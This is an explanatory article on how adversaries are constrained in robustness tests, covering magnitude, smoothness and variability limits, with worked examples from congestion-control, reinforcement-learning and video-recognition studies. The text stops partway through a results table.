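# Limiting an adversary's strength in robustness tests: magnitude, smoothness and variability constraints

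## What an adversarial robustness test is, and what limits the adversary

An adversarial robustness test measures how badly a system can perform when an optimiser, rather than chance, picks the disturbances it meets. Researchers run such tests on image classifiers, self-driving software, robots, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and programs that regulate internet traffic. The *system under test* is the controller, policy or model whose robustness is being measured, and it stays fixed during the test. The *adversary* is the optimiser, which tries disturbances, measures their effect on the system's performance, and searches for more damaging ones.

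Despite the name, the adversary need not stand for a human attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists finding worst-case behaviour as a reason for testing, separate from defending against attackers. Part of its argument is that random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, so they can hardly distinguish the system from one that never fails. An optimiser that steers towards the failure has a better chance of finding it.

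### The test as a maximisation

Take a system that acts over time, in steps numbered $t = 1, \dots, T$. At each step the adversary makes one change, the *perturbation* $\delta_t$, and over the whole run it produces a sequence $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T)$. Write $J(\delta)$ for the damage that the sequence does, meaning the loss of performance by whatever measure the tester has chosen. The limits on the adversary allow some sequences and forbid others. The allowed ones form the *admissible set* $\mathcal{A}$, and the test asks for

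$$D(\mathcal{A}) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{A}} J(\delta).$$

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, set up the same problem with the sign reversed. Their adversary minimises a safety score, and a run counts as a failure once the score drops below a threshold. They hold the system and its surroundings fixed, so only the perturbations can change the outcome.

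Choosing $J$ takes some care. An adversary that controls a network link could cut the link's capacity to zero, and any program would then perform terribly, but nobody would learn anything about the program. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, deal with this by scoring the system against a reference. Where higher performance is better, their score is

$$\frac{\text{reference} - \text{system}}{\max(\text{reference},\ \text{system})}.$$

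If the reference is the capacity of the link, a program that gets 40 of an available 50 megabits per second (Mbps) scores 0.2. A program that gets 1 of an available 1 Mbps scores zero, even if the connection feels slow to its user. The adversary therefore gains nothing by creating conditions in which no system could do well, and has to find conditions in which the system could have done well but did not.

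The adversary's objective can also cover either the next decision or a whole run. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) separates adversaries that push the system's next decision away from what it would have been from adversaries that minimise the reward over a whole run. The second kind can choose a step that looks harmless now because it leads to a lower reward twenty steps later. Some adversaries, such as AdvNet's, write out the whole sequence of perturbations in advance; others choose each perturbation after seeing how the system responded to the last. The maximisation above covers both, since the limits apply to the resulting sequence however it was chosen.

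### Changing the readings or changing the world

Congestion controllers illustrate the two places where an adversary can act. A congestion controller is the part of a computer's networking software that decides how fast to send data. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast fills queues along the route. Many controllers estimate the delay on a route without queues using the minimum round-trip time, which is the shortest time yet measured between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement.

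An *input perturbation* changes the system's measurements without changing the world. If the true minimum round-trip time is 20 milliseconds and the adversary may shift the reading by up to 5%, the controller receives a value between 19 and 21 milliseconds. An *environment perturbation* changes the world, which the system then measures correctly. For example, the adversary might lower the link's available bandwidth from 60 Mbps to 20 Mbps, and the controller would then measure the real queues and delays that result.

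Schott and colleagues point out that a false reading at one step affects the future only if it changes the system's decision at that step. For example, a controller that ignores round-trip times is unaffected by any perturbation of them, however large. A change to the environment, however, alters the next state directly, whatever the system decides, and the rest of the run continues from that altered state.

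### Three kinds of limit

A robustness test is meaningless if the adversary has no limits. Carlini and colleagues note that an unconstrained attacker could simply flip bits inside the model it is meant to fool. They add that unless the tester states what the adversary may do, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible or trivial to refute. A robustness result therefore always depends on the admissible set, which defines what the adversary was allowed to do, and "this controller lost 10% of its throughput" means little without it.

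A *magnitude limit* bounds the size of the perturbation at every step:

$$|\delta_t| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t.$$

For an environment perturbation, it is often more natural to bound the quantity itself, for example by keeping bandwidth between a minimum and a maximum. Research on image classifiers mostly uses magnitude limits too, such as letting the adversary change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. Unlike a single image, a sequence has values that follow one another in time, and a magnitude limit does not constrain their order.

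A *smoothness limit* bounds the change from one step to the next:

$$|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}| \le r \quad \text{for every } t \ge 2.$$

A magnitude limit implies a weak smoothness limit. If every perturbation lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, no step from one perturbation to the next can exceed $2\varepsilon$, so a smoothness limit of $r$ adds a constraint only when $r < 2\varepsilon$.

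A *variability limit* bounds change that has been added up or averaged over a stretch of time. With a window of $k$ steps it reads

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=t-k+1}^{t} |\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}| \le v \quad \text{for every window.}$$

If the window covers the whole run, this becomes a limit on total movement. Replacing the differences with the sizes $|\delta_i|$ gives a limit on total effort instead. Both cap a total but leave the adversary some freedom over when to use it, unlike a smoothness limit.

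*CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for testing congestion controllers in which the adversary is a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and reward. At regular intervals, the agent observes the state of the network and then either distorts an input to the controller, such as the minimum round-trip time, or sets an external condition, such as the bandwidth for the next step. The controller runs unmodified over an emulated link that carries real packets. Explicit constraints limit the "magnitude, temporal smoothness, or long-term variability" of the agent's actions, and developers can adjust them to produce anything from mild disturbance to severe stress. Chen and colleagues state that their bandwidth tests assume no deliberate attacker. Bandwidth fluctuates without one, and the adversary searches for fluctuations that harm the controller's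 performance.

Usage of these terms varies. Chen and colleagues call their constraint a smoothness budget, but it is a variability limit as defined above, because it averages the changes in bandwidth over a sliding window.

### Loosening a limit cannot make the worst case milder

Suppose a tester raises the magnitude limit from 1 to 2. Every sequence that was allowed before is still allowed, including the most damaging one, and some new sequences have joined. The maximum over the larger set is therefore at least as high as the maximum over the smaller one. In symbols,

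$$\mathcal{A}_1 \subseteq \mathcal{A}_2 \;\Rightarrow\; D(\mathcal{A}_1) \le D(\mathcal{A}_2).$$

The same is true of loosening $r$ or $v$, or of removing a limit. The argument holds for any system, however irregular.

The nesting argument assumes that the measure of damage stays the same, which is easier to violate than it looks. For example, CCLab's bandwidth adversary is penalized whenever queuing delay falls below a threshold. That threshold comes from random bandwidth traces drawn under the same limits as the adversary's, so loosening the limits can also move the threshold. If it moves, the adversary's objective changes slightly, and nesting alone no longer determines how the two results should compare.

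Nesting also does not rank limits of different kinds. For example, an adversary with a magnitude limit of 2 and a smoothness limit of 0.1 can hold a steady perturbation of 2 but cannot jump between $+1$ and $-1$. An adversary with a magnitude limit of 1 and no smoothness limit can make that jump but cannot reach 2. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so neither adversary is stronger in general.

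### A test reports the worst sequence it found

Everything so far concerns the true maximum, which testers almost never know. Carlini and colleagues observe that the worst case is usually intractable to compute exactly. For a system that acts over many steps the number of possible sequences grows explosively with the length of the run. What the tester gets is the best sequence the search came up with, $\hat\delta$, and for that one

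$$J(\hat\delta) \le D(\mathcal{A}).$$

The reported damage is a lower bound on the true damage, which much of the literature expresses as an upper bound on robustness. When the search misses the most damaging admissible sequence, the gap between reported and true damage is due to *incomplete search*.

A test is therefore stronger evidence of vulnerability than of robustness. If it finds heavy damage, it produces a specific sequence that anyone can replay. If it finds little damage, the system may be robust or the adversary may be poor. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about the standard benchmark for image classifiers in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They write that a good score can reflect "a strong defense or simply a weak attack", and the benchmark offers no way to tell which. Corso and colleagues are a little more hopeful about physical systems, where confidence grows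 as more sampling finds no failure. But proving that no failure exists requires formal verification, which reasons mathematically about every possible execution and often cannot handle large systems.

For four of the six controllers in CCLab's bandwidth tests, a trace built to hurt a different controller cut utilisation further than the trace built for that controller. All the traces obeyed the same limits, so in these four cases the dedicated adversary had failed to find a more damaging trace that the limits allowed.

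When the search is incomplete, the damage it finds can even shrink as the adversary gains freedom. Ahmed and colleagues tried describing a network link by the individual moments at which it could deliver a packet, and searched for bad sequences with a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidates. Against BBR, a congestion controller from Google, the best score was 14.31% with 25 such moments and 5.91% with 100. The set of 100-moment sequences does not strictly contain the set of 25-moment ones, so this result does not contradict the argument above. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower score to the search running out of time in the larger space.

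Nesting therefore gives testers an easy check. Measurement noise aside, if a looser limit produces less damage on the same measure, the search under that limit must have missed a stronger attack. Carlini and colleagues include a version of this in their checklist: a larger perturbation budget should strictly increase the attack's success rate. Nesting doesn't guarantee a strict increase, since the worst case may stay level over some range, for instance once every attack already succeeds, but the lack of an increase is still a sensible warning sign.

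Noise can also push the "lower bound" above the true value unless the winning sequence is measured again. Two runs of the same real software under the same conditions rarely give identical scores, so an adversary that tries hundreds of sequences and keeps the highest scorer will tend to keep one whose score was raised by chance. Ahmed and colleagues found that such winners scored significantly lower on average when rerun, so they reserve part of the search time for repeated trials of the leading candidates and then re-evaluate the final choice independently.

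### Smoother does not mean weaker

The three limits do not form a single scale of severity on which jagged perturbations are the harshest and smooth ones the gentlest, as a small example shows.

Suppose each perturbation has size at most 1 and the run lasts ten steps. The first system starts at $x = 0$ and adds each perturbation to $x$. A constant perturbation of $+1$, which is as smooth as a sequence can be, brings $x$ to 10. No allowed sequence can move $x$ further from 0, because each step changes it by at most 1. A perturbation that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ changes as much from step to step as the magnitude limit allows, but it only moves $x$ back and forth between 1 and 0.

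The second system outputs the change in the perturbation, $y_t = \delta_t - \delta_{t-1}$, from the second step on. The constant perturbation now produces zero output, while the alternating one produces an output of size 2 at every step, the largest possible.

| Perturbation | Change per step | Accumulating system: furthest from 0 | Difference system: largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant $+1$ | 0 | 10 | 0 |
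| Alternating $+1$, $-1$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both systems are linear, which means that the output is a weighted sum of past perturbations. An adversary with only a magnitude limit therefore does best by giving each perturbation the same sign as its weight, so that every term moves the output in the same direction. The accumulating system's weights are all $+1$, so the best plan is to keep pushing in one direction, while the difference system has one weight of $+1$ and one of $-1$, so the best plan is to switch direction. Most controllers worth testing are not linear and have no such weights, which is a large part of why testers need an optimiser.

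Adding a smoothness limit of 0.5 leaves the accumulating system's worst case at 10, because the constant sequence already satisfies the limit, but reduces the difference system's worst case from 2 to 0.5. An adversary's strength therefore depends on how the system responds to the perturbations as well as on the limits. Queues in a network behave much like the accumulating system. In one of CCLab's bandwidth traces, capacity rose and fell in slow waves that each did little harm, but the leftover delay built up until a low-priority controller called TCP LP cut its sending rate sharply.

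## Limits on the size of a perturbation

If a system reads a single number, the size of a perturbation is its absolute value. Most systems read several numbers at once. A walking robot's controller, for example, receives the positions and speeds of many joints at every step. The perturbation $\delta_t$ is then a list of $d$ numbers, and the tester has to choose how to measure its size.

A common choice is the largest entry, which gives a maximum-per-coordinate limit:

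$$\|\delta_t\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_{t,i}| \le \varepsilon.$$

Under this limit the adversary can shift every number by $\varepsilon$ at the same time. A Euclidean limit bounds the length of the whole list instead:

$$\|\delta_t\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_{t,i}^2} \le \varepsilon.$$

Under this limit, the numbers share one budget, so a large change to one leaves less for the others. Both kinds of limit are in current use. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which studies control policies with some of their neural connections removed, allows for either.

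With two other kinds of limit, the allowed change depends on the true value. A percentage limit lets a reading deviate by up to a fraction $\mu$ of its true value, $|\delta_t| \le \mu |x_t|$. An absolute range keeps the perturbed value between two fixed endpoints. If the range is 1 to 96 Mbps and the true bandwidth is 90, the adversary can add at most 6 Mbps or subtract up to 89.

### The same number can mean different limits

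If an adversary moves each of $d$ numbers by $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.1 for one number, 1 for a hundred and 10 for ten thousand. A Euclidean limit of 1 spread evenly over ten thousand numbers allows each to move by only 0.01, although the adversary may instead move a single number by 1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) therefore makes the threshold depend on the kind of limit and the number of inputs, so that the average ratio of signal to perturbation stays constant. A Euclidean threshold then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

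The effect is easy to see in the simulated robots that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, used to test learned policies. They set a maximum-per-coordinate limit for each robot:

| Robot | Numbers in the state | Limit per number | Longest perturbation (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
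| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 1.45 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.2 | 2.11 |

Ant's limit is four times Walker2d's, but its longest perturbation is ten times as long.

Units also matter. A limit of 0.05 on raw readings could mean 0.05 radians for one reading and 0.05 metres per second for another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid mixing units by normalising the state before applying the limit. Their limits still range from 0.05 for Walker2d to 1.5 for a reaching task. For Atari video games the limit is 1/255, or one brightness level per pixel. A claim that a policy withstands "a perturbation of 0.2" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task.

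Rescaling can also make the limit depend on the units of measurement. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested large pretrained forecasting models and multiplied the limit by the variance of the input series, so that series of different scales would be comparable. But variance has squared units. For a series of electricity demand with a standard deviation of 2 megawatts and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the variance is 4, so each reading may move by 0.4 megawatts, a fifth of the standard deviation. If the same series is written in kilowatts, the variance is 4,000,000 and each reading may move by 400,000 kilowatts, or 200 standard deviations. Unless the series has already been standardised, the formula should use the standard deviation instead of the variance.

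How large a perturbation a percentage limit allows depends on the quantity being perturbed. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) presented a learned congestion controller, later renamed Canopy, and tested it by changing the measured queuing delay by up to 5%. CCLab's adversary changes the minimum round-trip time by up to 5%. On a link with a minimum round-trip time of 20 milliseconds and a queuing delay of 3 milliseconds, the first limit allows a change of 0.15 milliseconds and the second allows 1 millisecond. If a controller estimates queuing delay by subtracting the minimum round-trip time from the current one, a 1-millisecond change in the minimum makes its estimate wrong by a third. When the queue is empty, a percentage limit on queuing delay allows no perturbation.

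### Giving each input its own limit

A single $\varepsilon$ also ignores how inputs vary together. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, give the example of a credit application, where age and number of dependents are related, so an adversary that changes them independently can invent implausible applicants. They replace the usual limit with

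$$\|\Omega\,\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix of weights and $p$ selects the way of measuring size ($2$ for Euclidean, $\infty$ for the largest entry).

If $\Omega$ is diagonal with weights $w_i$, input $i$ can move by at most $\varepsilon / w_i$. Choosing $w_i = 1/\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that input, makes each allowance proportional to the input's spread. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an income with a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars may move by 2,000 dollars, and an age with a standard deviation of 12 years by 1.2 years. The weights can also reflect how much each input matters to the classifier's output. Erdemir and colleagues try larger allowances for inputs that matter more, and they exclude inputs that an attacker cannot change without breaking the malicious program.

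To account for correlation, they use the Mahalanobis distance:

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta} \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. For two inputs with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 4.47, although both changes have a Euclidean length of 1.41. A limit of 2 on the Mahalanobis distance therefore allows the first change but excludes the second, because it moves the inputs in opposite directions when they usually rise and fall together.

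Erdemir and colleagues trained classifiers on perturbed examples, setting the limits so that uniform and non-uniform perturbations had about the same average Euclidean length. They then attacked a detector of malicious PDF files with a method that alters the files themselves. The detector stopped 11.1% of the attacks after ordinary training, 87.4% after training with a uniform limit, and 92.9% after training with a Mahalanobis limit. The gap between the two limits was sometimes much wider in spam detection. Against one standard attack, training with a uniform limit stopped 40.2% of attempts and training with a Mahalanobis limit stopped 81.3%. So the shape of the set of allowed perturbations matters even when their average size is about the same. It is less certain that the Mahalanobis limit picks out realistic inputs, because the argument linking distance to plausibility assumes that the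 data follow a Gaussian distribution.

### How much damage a limit can permit

If a system's decisions change gradually with its readings, a tester can use the limit on the size of an input perturbation to directly calculate the worst damage it could do.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, prove such a result for policies that must keep a cost low, such as the cost of collisions. In state $s$, the policy $\pi(\cdot|s)$ assigns a probability to each action. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how far two such sets of probabilities differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The main assumption is that near $s$ the policy has a Lipschitz constant $L$, which caps its sensitivity:

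$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s'),\, \pi(\cdot|s)\big) \le L\,\|s' - s\|_p.$$

The adversary falsifies the reading of $s$ at one step only, by at most $\varepsilon$. Each step costs between 0 and $C_m$, and a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later costs less weight. Let $p_s$ be the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state from $s$. The extra expected cost is then at most

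$$2L\varepsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

In the proof, a false reading within $\varepsilon$ changes the action probabilities by at most $L\varepsilon$ in total variation distance. The bracket is the maximum cost of any action, with $p_s C_m$ covering the immediate cost and the other term covering all later costs. The expected cost therefore changes by at most $2L\varepsilon$ times the bracket.

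With $L = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $C_m = 1$ and $p_s = 0.1$, the bound is $0.05 \times 9.1 = 0.455$, compared with a maximum total cost of 10. Halving either the limit or the policy's sensitivity halves the bound.

The guarantee becomes much weaker once the adversary can falsify every reading. Liu and colleagues also bound the cost of a whole run, assuming that $L$ holds in every state. With the same numbers, the adversary could add up to 8.6 to the permitted cost, which hardly improves on the obvious maximum of 10. They call the bound tight because the added cost goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ or $L$ does, but that doesn't show it is accurate at the values a tester would use. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a similar theorem by Zhang, Chen and colleagues rules nothing out unless the perturbation changes the action probabilities by less than about 1%.

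The Lipschitz assumption also excludes many systems. A deterministic controller that switches actions when a reading crosses a threshold has no finite $L$ at the threshold, because an arbitrarily small perturbation there can raise the total variation distance from 0 to 1. Hand-written congestion controllers contain many such thresholds.

The theory suggests a useful approach where designers can reduce a policy's sensitivity. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained policies with a penalty for changing their actions in response to permitted perturbations. For Humanoid, the strongest of five attacks cut an ordinary policy's reward from 5,271 to 884, but one penalised policy's only from 6,624 to 6,074. The penalty helped less for Hopper, a one-legged robot, whose reward fell from 3,523 to 1,403 with the penalty and from 3,168 to 733 without it.

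Yang and colleagues did something similar for congestion control. They started from Orca, in which a neural network periodically multiplies a conventional controller's congestion window by a factor between a quarter and four. The window is the amount of data the controller may have in transit. During training, they rewarded the network when a verifier could prove that changing the measured queuing delay by up to 5% would change the window by at most 1%. The resulting controller fully satisfied this condition at 44% to 70% of time steps, compared with under 5% for Orca. Random noise of up to 5% cut bandwidth use, as a share of what was available, by as much as 18% for Orca and at most 2% for the new controller.

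### Minimum round-trip time perturbed by 5% and 50%

CCLab's input experiment tests two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, and two that follow hand-written rules, BBR and TCP Vegas. All four use the minimum round-trip time, and the adversary can change that reading at every step by up to 5% in one version of the test and 50% in the other.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate adversary against each controller, rewarding it for lowering utilisation without also lowering queuing delay. Of 18 simulated bandwidth traces, they picked 4 at random for training and used the other 14 for testing. They ran each test three times per trace and averaged the results. They also replaced the adversary with random perturbations. Utilisation, in percent, was as follows:

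| Controller | No perturbation | Adversary, ±5% | Adversary, ±50% | Random noise (range not stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 81.36 | 80.48 | 73.67 | 83.75 |
| Canopy | 94.32 | 94.22 | 91.70 | 93.35 |
| BBR | 81.46 | 76.94 | 66.78 | 72.55 |
| Vegas | 70.94 | 70.82 | 60.33 | 70.03 |

At 5%, only BBR lost much, about 4.5 percentage points. The losses of 0.10 for Canopy and 0.12 for Vegas are too small to interpret, since the results include no measure of spread between runs. At 50%, BBR lost 14.7 points, Vegas 10.6, Orca 7.7 and Canopy 2.6.

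Raising the limit from 5% to 50% roughly tripled BBR's loss, while Vegas went from almost no loss to a large one. Testing Vegas only at 5% would have missed this weakness. But some of Vegas's loss at 50% may reflect more cautious sending, because its average queuing delay also fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.74 milliseconds.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers are more robust to this kind of perturbation. The figures at 50% support that conclusion for these four controllers, although Orca's advantage over Vegas is only three points. Canopy's small losses are less surprising because its designers trained it to be robust to noisy delay readings.

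Two differences may explain why Orca's result at 5% seems to conflict with the 18% loss that Yang and colleagues found under random noise alone of the same nominal size. They perturbed queuing delay instead of minimum round-trip time, and 18% was the worst result they saw, whereas CCLab's figures are averages over 14 traces, which can hide a trace on which the controller does very badly.

The random-noise results are harder to use because Chen and colleagues' table of noise results does not show which range the noise came from. They state that it was the same range as the adversary's perturbations, but there were two, 5% and 50%. If it was 50%, random noise alone accounts for 8.9 of the 14.7 points of utilisation that BBR lost to the adversary. If it was 5%, random noise lowered BBR's utilisation more than the adversary did.

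Even that would not prove the adversary searched badly, because random noise is not constrained to keep queuing delay high. On three traces recorded from real networks, noise cut BBR's utilisation from 90.09% to 81.03%, below the 83.13% under the adversary at 50%. But it also cut average queuing delay from 29.1 to 16.3 milliseconds, so BBR had moved to a slower setting with shorter queues. Noise raised Orca's utilisation on both the simulated and the recorded traces.

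Results on the recorded traces were otherwise similar, with one difference in order. At 50%, Vegas lost the most (11.5 points), followed by BBR (7.0), Orca (4.3) and Canopy (1.1). Chen and colleagues describe the changes at 5% as minimal for every controller, but BBR lost 4.6 points at that level, as much as on the simulated traces.

BBR's loss at 5% is more serious if real readings are ever that wrong. Chen and colleagues assert that perturbations of around 5% capture realistic measurement noise, but they do not measure that noise. They present 50% only as a stress test. Yang and colleagues name some causes of noise, such as delayed acknowledgements and congestion on the return path, but also give no measured amount. Recorded measurements would be needed to settle the question. The amount matters in practice because a little noise in congestion signals can badly distort a controller's estimate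 of its fair share of a link, as Agarwal, Arun and Seshan note in *FRCC*. They cite earlier work in which variation in delay left some connections with almost no bandwidth under several controllers, including BBR.

### What a magnitude limit leaves open

A magnitude limit applies to each perturbation separately, so it does not make perturbations consistent with one another. Forecasting models, for example, read a sliding window of past values, and each value appears in many overlapping windows. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that earlier attacks computed a new perturbation for every window. An attack could raise the three o'clock reading by $\varepsilon$ in one window and lower it by $\varepsilon$ in the next. Both windows satisfy the limit, but a single falsified record could not contain both values. Su and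 colleagues require each time stamp to have the same perturbation in every window that contains it.

That makes the sequence consistent, but it can still change abruptly. When Chen and colleagues first let CCLab's adversary control bandwidth, they limited it only to between 1 and 96 Mbps, the range found in the traces that Canopy's designers had used. Each value was therefore unremarkable on its own, but against Orca the adversary repeatedly raised the bandwidth from 1 to 96 Mbps in one step and dropped it back to 1 in the next. A controller that has slowed down for 1 Mbps leaves nearly all of the link idle when the capacity jumps, and one that has sped up for 96 Mbps floods the queue when the capacity drops, so Orca had both low utilisation and high delay. Chen and colleagues judged the trace unrealistic and of little use for understanding the controller, since such jumps would trivially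 force bad performance.

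## Limits on how fast a perturbation can change

A tight enough smoothness limit would have stopped CCLab's first bandwidth adversary from jumping between 1 and 96 Mbps. Testers normally combine such a limit with a magnitude limit:

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}\| \le r.$$

With a smoothness limit of 5 Mbps per step, the adversary would have needed 19 steps to get from 1 to 96 Mbps, which would have given Orca some time to adjust. In general, crossing the whole range from $-\varepsilon$ to $+\varepsilon$ takes $2\varepsilon/r$ steps, rounded up, or ten steps for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $r = 0.2$. At $r = 2\varepsilon$, the adversary can cross the range in one step, so the smoothness limit adds no restriction beyond the magnitude limit.

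The tester also has to decide how large the perturbation can be at the start. If the limit applies only from the second step on, the adversary can begin at full size. If the perturbation has to start from zero, reaching full size takes $\varepsilon/r$ steps, or five in the same example.

### Fast oscillations shrink, slow drift does not

Suppose the perturbation is a sine wave, $\delta_t = A\sin(\omega t)$, where $\omega$ is the angular frequency in radians per step and the period is $2\pi/\omega$ steps. The change from one step to the next is

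$$\delta_t - \delta_{t-1} = 2A\sin(\omega/2)\,\cos\!\big(\omega(t - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

The cosine never exceeds 1 in size. So the wave satisfies the smoothness limit, wherever in its cycle the steps happen to fall, if

$$A \le \frac{r}{2\sin(\omega/2)}.$$

The magnitude limit separately requires $A \le \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $r = 0.2$, the largest amplitudes are:

| Period of the wave, in steps | Largest amplitude |
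|---|---|
| 2 (alternating every step) | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.64 |
| 32 or more | 1.00 |

For slow waves the formula is close to $r/\omega$, so doubling the period roughly doubles the amplitude until the magnitude limit takes over.

A tester can use the formula to work out which weaknesses a smoothness limit will hide. If a robot's legs resonate with a period of four steps, the adversary in this example can drive the resonance at only 14% of full amplitude. The limit barely restricts a steady push, so the adversary can still exploit a robot that slowly drifts off course under one.

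### Penalising roughness

An alternative is to penalise rapid change instead of forbidding it. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, attacked networks that recognise human actions in video by adding a uniform tint to each frame. The perturbation of a frame is therefore just three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The optimiser tries to make the network misclassify the video while keeping down both the size of the tint and its roughness, which for $T$ frames is

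$$\frac{1}{3T}\sum_t \|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t\|_2^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{3T}\sum_t \|\delta_{t+1} - 2\delta_t + \delta_{t-1}\|_2^2.$$

The first term penalises any change between neighbouring frames, which a viewer would see as flicker. The second penalises changes in the rate at which the tint changes, so it is zero while the tint brightens steadily and large where the tint spikes. For a sine wave with amplitude $A$ and frequency $\omega$ radians per frame, the differences in the first and second terms have amplitudes $2A\sin(\omega/2)$ and $4A\sin^2(\omega/2)$, so the second term shrinks faster as the frequency falls. If two tints have the same mean-square size, one that alternates every frame incurs about 186 times the penalty of one with a period of 20 frames.

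Making the perturbation smoother also made it larger. Pony and colleagues tested this on a juggling video that they chose because it was hard to attack. They made one perturbation that minimised size and another that minimised roughness, and both fooled the network. The first had an average size of 2.97% of the pixel range and an average frame-to-frame change of 4.84%. The second had an average size of 7.45% and an average change of 2.20%. Pony and colleagues found the second less noticeable even though it was two and a half times as large, so size alone is a poor guide to what a viewer will notice.

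Another experiment tested whether the order of the values matters. A single pattern designed to work on any video, with each value limited to 20% of the pixel range, fooled the I3D network on 93.0% of videos. Randomly shuffling the same values lowered the rate to 42.0%. Shuffling leaves the sizes of the values unchanged, so their arrangement must account for the difference. Timing may not explain all of it, though, because the shuffle mixed up the colours as well as the frames.

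In another demonstration, Pony and colleagues produced the tint with a coloured LED bulb in a real room. The bulb's brightening and dimming time limited how fast the tint could change, so they made the pattern smoother.

### Environments that change at a bounded rate

Many features of the world also change gradually, such as traffic or the mass of a part that wears down. In *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) therefore bounded how fast an environment's rewards and transition probabilities (the chances of reaching each possible next state) can change. They note that the bound should apply to elapsed time instead of the number of steps. A limit of 0.2 per step allows a change of 2 per second if a controller acts ten times a second, but 20 per second if it acts a hundred times.

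Lecarpentier and Rachelson's planner is given the current environment but not its future, so it plans for the worst future that the limit on change allows. If the environment can change by at most $L$ per step, then after $n$ steps it lies within $nL$ of its present condition. Finding the exact worst case is hard because each future environment must also lie within $L$ of the one before, so the environments cannot be chosen independently. Lecarpentier and Rachelson drop that requirement and keep only the limit on distance from the present. The adversary may then be at $+5L$ after five steps and $-6L$ after six, a jump of $11L$ that the original limit forbids. Since the relaxed set contains every sequence in the original one, searching it fully can overstate the worst case but never understate it.

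In a small grid world, this planner always took the longer route to a goal because the shorter one might become slippery. Its returns varied less from one future to another than those of a planner that assumed present conditions would last, but they were lower when the shorter route stayed safe.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, applied a similar limit to the physical parameters of simulated robots, such as friction and the mass of the torso. At each step the adversary picks an increment $b_t$ with $\|b_t\| \le r$, and the parameters become

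$$\psi_t = \psi_{t-1} + b_t.$$

The damage the adversary can do next depends on the parameters' current values, $\psi$, so Zouitine and colleagues make $\psi$ part of the state. The adversary then chooses from the same set of increments at every step, and they prove that the usual method of computing worst-case returns, by repeatedly updating estimates, still converges. This guarantee holds only if the policy can observe $\psi$.

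They also bound how quickly slow change can alter a policy's expected return. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. Let $L_P$ cap the total change in the transition probabilities from one step to the next, and let $L_r$ cap the change in rewards. If the environment froze at one step instead of the next, the policy's return would differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma L_P}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma}.$$

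With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_P = 0.001$ and fixed rewards, the bound grows by 9.9 per step. After eleven steps it exceeds the maximum possible return of 100, so it no longer excludes any outcome. A smoothness limit that looks very tight can therefore guarantee almost nothing about performance over a long run.

The experiments used five robots with three adjustable parameters each. Zouitine and colleagues scaled every parameter's range to run from 0 to 1 and set $r = 0.001$. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, so a parameter needed the entire run to cross its range once. They compared two ways of training a policy. M2TD3 is an existing method whose adversary can pick any parameters at every step, while TC-M2TD3 restricts that adversary to small increments. They then trained a new drifting adversary against each finished policy. In a separate test, they held the parameters fixed throughout each run and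 tried 1,000 combinations. The average rewards were:

| Robot | M2TD3, drifting adversary | TC-M2TD3, drifting adversary | TC-M2TD3, average over fixed parameters | TC-M2TD3, worst fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,622 | 7,181 | 7,367 | −271 |
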